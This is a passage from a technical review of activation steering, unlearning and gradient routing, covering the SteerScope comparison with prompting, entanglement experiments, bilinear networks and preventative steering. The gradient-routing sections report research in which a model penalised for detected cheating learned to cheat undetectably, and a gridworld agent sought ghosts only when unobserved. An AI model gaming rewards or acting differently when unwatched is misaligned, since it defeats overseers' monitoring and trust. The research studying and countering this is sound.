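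*GAPS* (2026) points out that most conditional methods add the whole steering vector when their condition is met. The model then gets the same side effects as it would from unconditional steering. *GAPS* proposes choosing, at each step of the response, which coordinates of the activation to change. Removing unwanted components from the vector would also help reduce these side effects, and the two approaches could be combined.

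### Comparing steering with prompting

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, a set of 15 measurements, to compare 19 activation methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of retraining. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 and up to 500 concepts. The task was to make the model bring a concept into its answers to unrelated questions. In the stronger prompting baseline, another language model wrote the instruction to do this, sometimes with examples.

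One measurement, concept expression, scores how clearly the concept appears on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven others cover side effects: relevance to the question, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness, two measures of social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and refusal of harmless requests. The last three measure how well an effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

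Yang and colleagues calculate the composite side effect by measuring how far each of the eleven scores falls below the unsteered model's, dividing each loss by the width of its scale, and averaging the results. Suppose fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale, knowledge falls from 60% to 57%, and nothing else changes. The scaled losses are 0.2 and 0.03, so the composite is 0.23/11, or about 0.02.

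They then run each method at up to 14 strengths and plot concept expression against the composite. Each adjustable method produces a curve that usually rises. Prompting has no strength setting, so it is a single point. An activation method would clearly beat prompting if any point on its curve had higher concept expression and a smaller composite.

No activation method did so on either model. The strongest, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by adding vectors at every layer, with a strength that depends on the activation. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. The table compares some of the methods on 50 concepts in the smaller model, each at the strength that gave the best overall balance. The first three numeric columns are for English prompts, on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows the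 share of the overall improvement that remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Effect kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to a subspace | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
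| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The difference in means had about a third as much effect on the concept as the prompt did, and it reduced relevance more than twice as much. In other languages, its loss of relevance rose to 0.61. Methods that train the edit on the model's outputs generally did better than methods that compute it from activations. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because an average over activations doesn't directly limit how the model's behaviour changes.

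The comparison with prompting doesn't depend much on how the side effects are weighted. Prompting remained unbeaten on the composite for more than 99.8% of a million random sets of weights on both models. With weights mostly concentrated on a few measurements, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

The composite is a poor measure of selective control. An edit that made 30% more jailbreaks succeed and changed nothing else would score only 0.027, far better than A-PSR, although few developers would accept it. Because the composite is an average, improvements can also cancel losses. Some weak edits improved the smaller model's knowledge scores, and reversing the vector eliminated the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the concept and the tested ability are linked inside the model, so even a composite that shows no change could hide several side effects.

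SteerScope also didn't test Steering Vector Dissection, the new coordinates, Angular Steering or the null-space method. It tested a different rotation method and two versions of PSR that adjust their strength to the activation, and none of them beat prompting. This makes it less likely that rotation or adaptive strength alone would beat prompting, but the untested methods might still do so.

Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering, because a developer can adjust its strength continuously and reach levels of concept expression that the prompt didn't reach. Their result means that these levels come with more side effects, but it doesn't mean that prompting is better for every purpose.

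Their benchmark measures how well a method adds a concept, which is easy to request in a prompt. Suppressing a learned goal may be harder to do by prompting. The maze and Heist agents take no instructions, so nobody can prompt them to ignore the cheese or the blue key, and a language model that has learned an unwanted goal may not drop it when told to.

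## Training a network so that behaviours can be edited separately

Nobody trained the networks in the earlier sections with later editing in mind. Developers could try to keep behaviours separate while a network learns them, but this will help only if entanglement causes the side effects of editing. Most of the evidence that it does is correlational, but Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) vary the entanglement itself in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

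Wybitul and colleagues studied unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology. Unlearning has much the same problem as steering, since removing biology can also damage what the model knows about chemistry or history. Earlier studies of entanglement in unlearning varied the data or the algorithm, whereas this experiment kept both fixed and varied the model.

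### Varying the entanglement

They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. They then used selective gradient masking, a training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which treats articles in three ways:

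- On biology articles, the whole network makes predictions, but only the biology parameters learn from them.
- On a random 10% of other articles, the biology parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual.

One model had no masking. The others had it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps.

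To measure entanglement, the researchers averaged each article's final-layer activations into a single point and compared the clouds of points for biology and other topics. By three standard measures, the clouds moved further apart as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, the researchers compared general articles with articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, since both groups had been treated the same way during masking. Those clouds also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much.

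### The damage from unlearning

The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting biology text while training it to stay good at other text. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes activations on biology text towards random directions and holds activations on other text in place. Weight divergence regularisation trains on other text while moving the weights away from their original values.

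They compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, an increase of 0.4 in the loss on biology. With gradient ascent and RMU, loss on other topics rose about a quarter as much in the least entangled models as in the model without masking. With weight divergence, the increase was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

Gradient ascent gives the clearest evidence, because the models split into the same two groups as in the entanglement measurements, with 40% masking or less in one and 60% or more in the other. The RMU result is less clear, because RMU did about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence in any model, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as those with much more. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods were not designed to protect, gradient ascent again did about four times more damage in the model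 without masking, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, since masking may also have changed other properties of the models. It likely changed where the knowledge is stored, by concentrating biology in a few parameters. Unlearning might then do less harm because it has fewer weights to change, even if overlap between activations matters little. The experiment rules out differences in data and algorithm, but it can't show whether the benefit comes from less overlap or from fewer weights to change. It also used only one model at each level of masking. Because unlearning changes weights, a steering vector might not benefit as much.

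### Two functions that share a variable

The design of a network may also affect how separable its functions are. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, trained small networks on an input with three parts, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the target

y = x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃,

where A and B are fixed matrices. They then tried to remove the first term and keep the second. Both terms need x₂, so a hidden unit that responds to x₂ in general would serve both.

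A unit in an ordinary ReLU network computes one weighted sum of its inputs, then applies the ReLU. A unit in a bilinear network multiplies two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x). If w covers only x₁ and v only x₂, the unit contributes only to the term that multiplies x₁ by x₂. A ReLU network has to approximate products indirectly. When x₁ and x₂ are single numbers, for example, it could combine units that approximate the squares in x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²], but nothing prevents those units from also responding to x₃.

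After training, the active units in the bilinear network each contributed to only one term, while most units in the ReLU network responded to all three inputs. The researchers then removed units in order of their importance to the first term. The bilinear network lost nearly all of that term but kept over 90% of its accuracy on the second. In the ReLU network, accuracy on the second term fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on the first.

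They also trained both networks briefly to get worse at the first term and better at the second, and computed a selectivity ratio:

selectivity = damage to the first term / damage to the second.

Damage to a term is the fall in its correlation with the network's output. If the correlations fall by 0.8 and 0.1, the ratio is 8. The bilinear network had a much higher ratio than the ReLU network at every level of complexity tested, although this advantage declined as the two terms became more complex. Like the SteeringSafety ratios for bias, this ratio can make a weak edit look better than it is.

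Nema and colleagues explain the separation by treating a bilinear network's function as a sum of orthogonal components. Let cᵢ be the current strength of component i and sᵢ its target strength. In an idealised model of training,

dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the network's two sets of weights represent that component. No other component appears in the equation, so training one strength towards zero leaves the others alone. The derivation assumes that the components are orthogonal and that the weights start out very small.

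The target in this experiment is a sum of products, so it suits a bilinear network unusually well. Both networks were also trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, like the one that encouraged separate modules in the five-function network. In a simpler test, gated layers called SwiGLU and GeGLU, which also multiply two sums, separated functions about as well as bilinear layers. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models already use such gated layers, yet steering them still has many side effects, so multiplication alone is not enough to prevent those effects.

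### Sending updates to chosen parameters

Selective gradient masking is a form of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the updates by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, parameter θᵢ changes by

Δθᵢ = −η mᵢ(x) ∂L/∂θᵢ,

where L is the loss on example x, η is the learning rate, and mᵢ(x) is 1 if the example may change that parameter and 0 if it may not. The mask affects only learning, so the whole network can still contribute to the prediction.

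Cloud and colleagues used this to train an agent with two separable goals. The agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to reach only the diamond. Its network had two subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that weighted their outputs. When the researchers could see which object the agent had reached, they updated only that object's expert and trained the gate to select it. When they couldn't, they updated the whole network. After training, they used only the diamond expert.

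With labels available for 5% of objects, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with an ordinary penalty for reaching a ghost learned to avoid ghosts when the researchers could see the outcome, and to go to nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

The diamond expert works wherever the objects are, unlike the cheese vector, which worked only near one location. Both experts receive the whole grid, so each can learn its own way of navigating, and removing one doesn't damage a routine the other uses. However, the network may have to learn navigation twice. The task is also tiny, and the method requires the agent to behave coherently with one expert missing, which larger networks may not do.

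In a 700-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a few hidden units in eight layers. Removing those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the removal wasn't selective. The researchers then trained the model briefly on general text, and afterwards on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge returned. After this retraining, the loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on virology text but only 0.03 higher on general text. Later methods avoid some of this damage by including some training without the removable part.

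### Incomplete labels

Gradient routing has an advantage over the seemingly simpler approach of leaving labelled unwanted examples out of training when other unwanted examples are unlabelled. Once the labelled examples have built useful features in the chosen parameters, those features also help with similar unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

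Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested routing at a larger scale in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave language models removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each capability by the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss, so a score of 1 means as good as the ordinary model. With labels for only half the data, removing modules from an 800-million-parameter model cut the average score on the removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering the labelled examples out of the training data cut it only to 0.85. With complete labels, routing closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

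Routing can also help when a monitor detects only some of a model's cheating. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by cheating. When they penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model learned to cheat in undetected ways on about 26% of attempts. When they instead sent updates from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and then removed those parameters, the model almost never cheated in any way. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training.

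This success came partly because the model kept cheating in the detectable way during training, so there was little pressure to discover other ways. Unwanted behaviour can survive if what the removable parameters learn from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones. Useful skills can also end up in the removable parameters and disappear with them. Ward and colleagues often found worse performance on the intended task than with an ordinary penalty.

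### Giving a concept a fixed direction

Another approach, concept anchoring, fixes a concept's direction before training. For example, a developer could choose a unit vector d and add the penalty λ(1 − dᵀh/‖h‖) to the loss whenever an example contains the concept. The penalty is zero when the activation h points along d and grows as the angle between them increases.

Cloud and colleagues did something similar with gradient routing in a language model with 303 million parameters. In 13 of the model's 20 layers, they blocked updates through all but one entry of the activation whenever the next word was "California". After training, the output vector for "California" aligned more closely with that entry than any other output vector did. Adding a number to the entry steered the model towards writing about California.

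The researcher knows this direction in advance, so doesn't have to estimate it from examples. But after "California", the words most closely aligned with the entry included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which the researchers hadn't routed. This generalisation helps when removing a broad subject, but subtracting from the entry to suppress California could also suppress Oregon. Anchoring controls where the network stores a concept but not which later computations depend on it.

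### Steering during training to prevent a trait

Preventative steering adds a trait's steering vector while the model is fine-tuned, then removes the vector before anyone uses the model. The vector is usually a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (state invented things as fact). The method doesn't give the trait its own parameters.

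Adding an unwanted trait during training can keep the weights from learning it. Suppose that, without steering, the weights would learn to produce a shift of size s along the trait's vector v. If the researcher adds αv during training, the weights need to produce only the remaining s − α. When α = s, they need to learn no shift, so the trait is no stronger than before training once the vector is removed.

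*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* applies this to teaching new facts. Learning facts that a model didn't know can also make it more willing to state things it doesn't know. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its original training, with each fact phrased as 20 different questions and answers. They compared preventative steering with subtracting the hallucination vector from the finished model, choosing the strength in each case that returned hallucination to its level before fine-tuning:

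| Model | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered when answering | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Preventative steering kept most of the new knowledge, while steering the finished model lost more than half of it. Steering the finished model also substantially reduced accuracy on a general-knowledge test, whereas preventative steering largely preserved it. The 14-point loss under preventative steering may come from facts that the model learned to recall only with the vector present, although the experiment doesn't test this.

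On medical data that didn't encourage bad traits, preventative steering lowered the model's sycophancy and hallucination scores from their starting levels almost to zero. The arithmetic predicts this, because when s is near zero the weights learn a shift of about −α. The model's general knowledge hardly declined, but the experiments don't show whether it also became too reluctant to agree or to answer. The evidence on new facts comes from one model and 20 questions about hallucination. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

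### What separation costs

All these training methods require someone to decide in advance what to separate. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, but someone still has to recognise the behaviour and find examples. A model with removable modules for virology and cybersecurity is no easier to edit if it later turns out to flatter its users. Nor do these methods make it easier to remove a goal that an agent has learned unexpectedly, which is the kind a developer would most want to remove.

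Separation also gives up some of the benefits of sharing parameters. Shilov and colleagues found that masking biology slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%, measured in computation. Roland and colleagues tested an older design with a separate module for each subject and no shared core. It performed poorly when some subjects had little data, because each module had to learn basic language separately. In their own method, a subject's examples update the shared core with an adjustable probability. Raising that probability helps the model learn the subject better but leaves more of that knowledge in the core when the subject's module is removed.

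Some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. If it didn't, a developer would have to repeat the routing at each stage.

### Selective removal from finished models

It is too late to build separation into most existing models. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) try to remove hazardous knowledge from three ordinary language models. They compare activations on matched hazardous and harmless prompts, and swap activations between the two to find which parts of the network matter. They then take the hazardous directions, subtract whatever these share with ordinary abilities, and remove the rest from the weights. Finally, they train the models further to strengthen the forgetting, using only updates orthogonal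 to the estimated gradients of the ordinary abilities.

In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on general tests. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy, so some of the knowledge probably remained.

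The overlap between hazardous and ordinary directions, measured by the same mean squared cosine as for the refusal planes, was between 0.19 and 0.32. When accuracy on the hazardous questions was about 43%, protecting the shared directions raised retained performance only from 94.8% to 95.7%. Much of the advantage over gradient ascent therefore seems to come from changing fewer parts of the model.

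In *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study image networks that perform several tasks with shared parameters. Unlearning methods designed for one task reduced performance on retained data by up to 25%. Part of the problem is that an update along g, the gradient of the loss on the data to forget, is rarely the least harmful. If H describes the curvature of the loss on everything else, the least harmful update points along H⁻¹g. Suppose g = (1, 1) and H has curvatures of 4 and 1 along the two axes. The updates (0.5, 0.5), along g, and (0.2, 0.8), along H⁻¹g, both raise the forget loss by 1, but the first adds 0.625 to the other loss and the second adds only 0.4.

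Their method gives each task its own subspace of a small trainable update and removes the parts of the forgetting gradient that conflict with retained data. In one test, the network had to forget how to divide 10% of its training images into labelled regions (segmentation), while still estimating depth and the direction of surfaces in them. Higher scores are better:

| Task and images | Before | After |
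|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, images to forget | 0.934 | 0.752 |
| Segmentation, other images | 0.935 | 0.860 |
| Depth, images to forget | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Surface direction, images to forget | 0.674 | 0.632 |

A network retrained without those segmentation labels scored 0.764 on the images to forget, so the method forgot about the right amount. Across all tests, it deviated from the ideal result 30.3% less than the best alternative did when an image had to be forgotten for every task, and 52.9% less when it had to be forgotten for only one. But what the method preserves depends on what the researchers choose to protect. When they stopped protecting segmentation on other images, the segmentation score on those images fell to 0.280, while depth was unaffected.

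Removal after training is also easier to reverse. When Das and Roy retrained their edited models on hazardous material, the knowledge returned, though more slowly than with other methods. Shilov and colleagues compared the two approaches by retraining models on biology until they fully recovered their knowledge of it. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text. A model trained with masking, whose biology parameters were then deleted, needed 92 million, about as many as a model that had never trained on biology articles.
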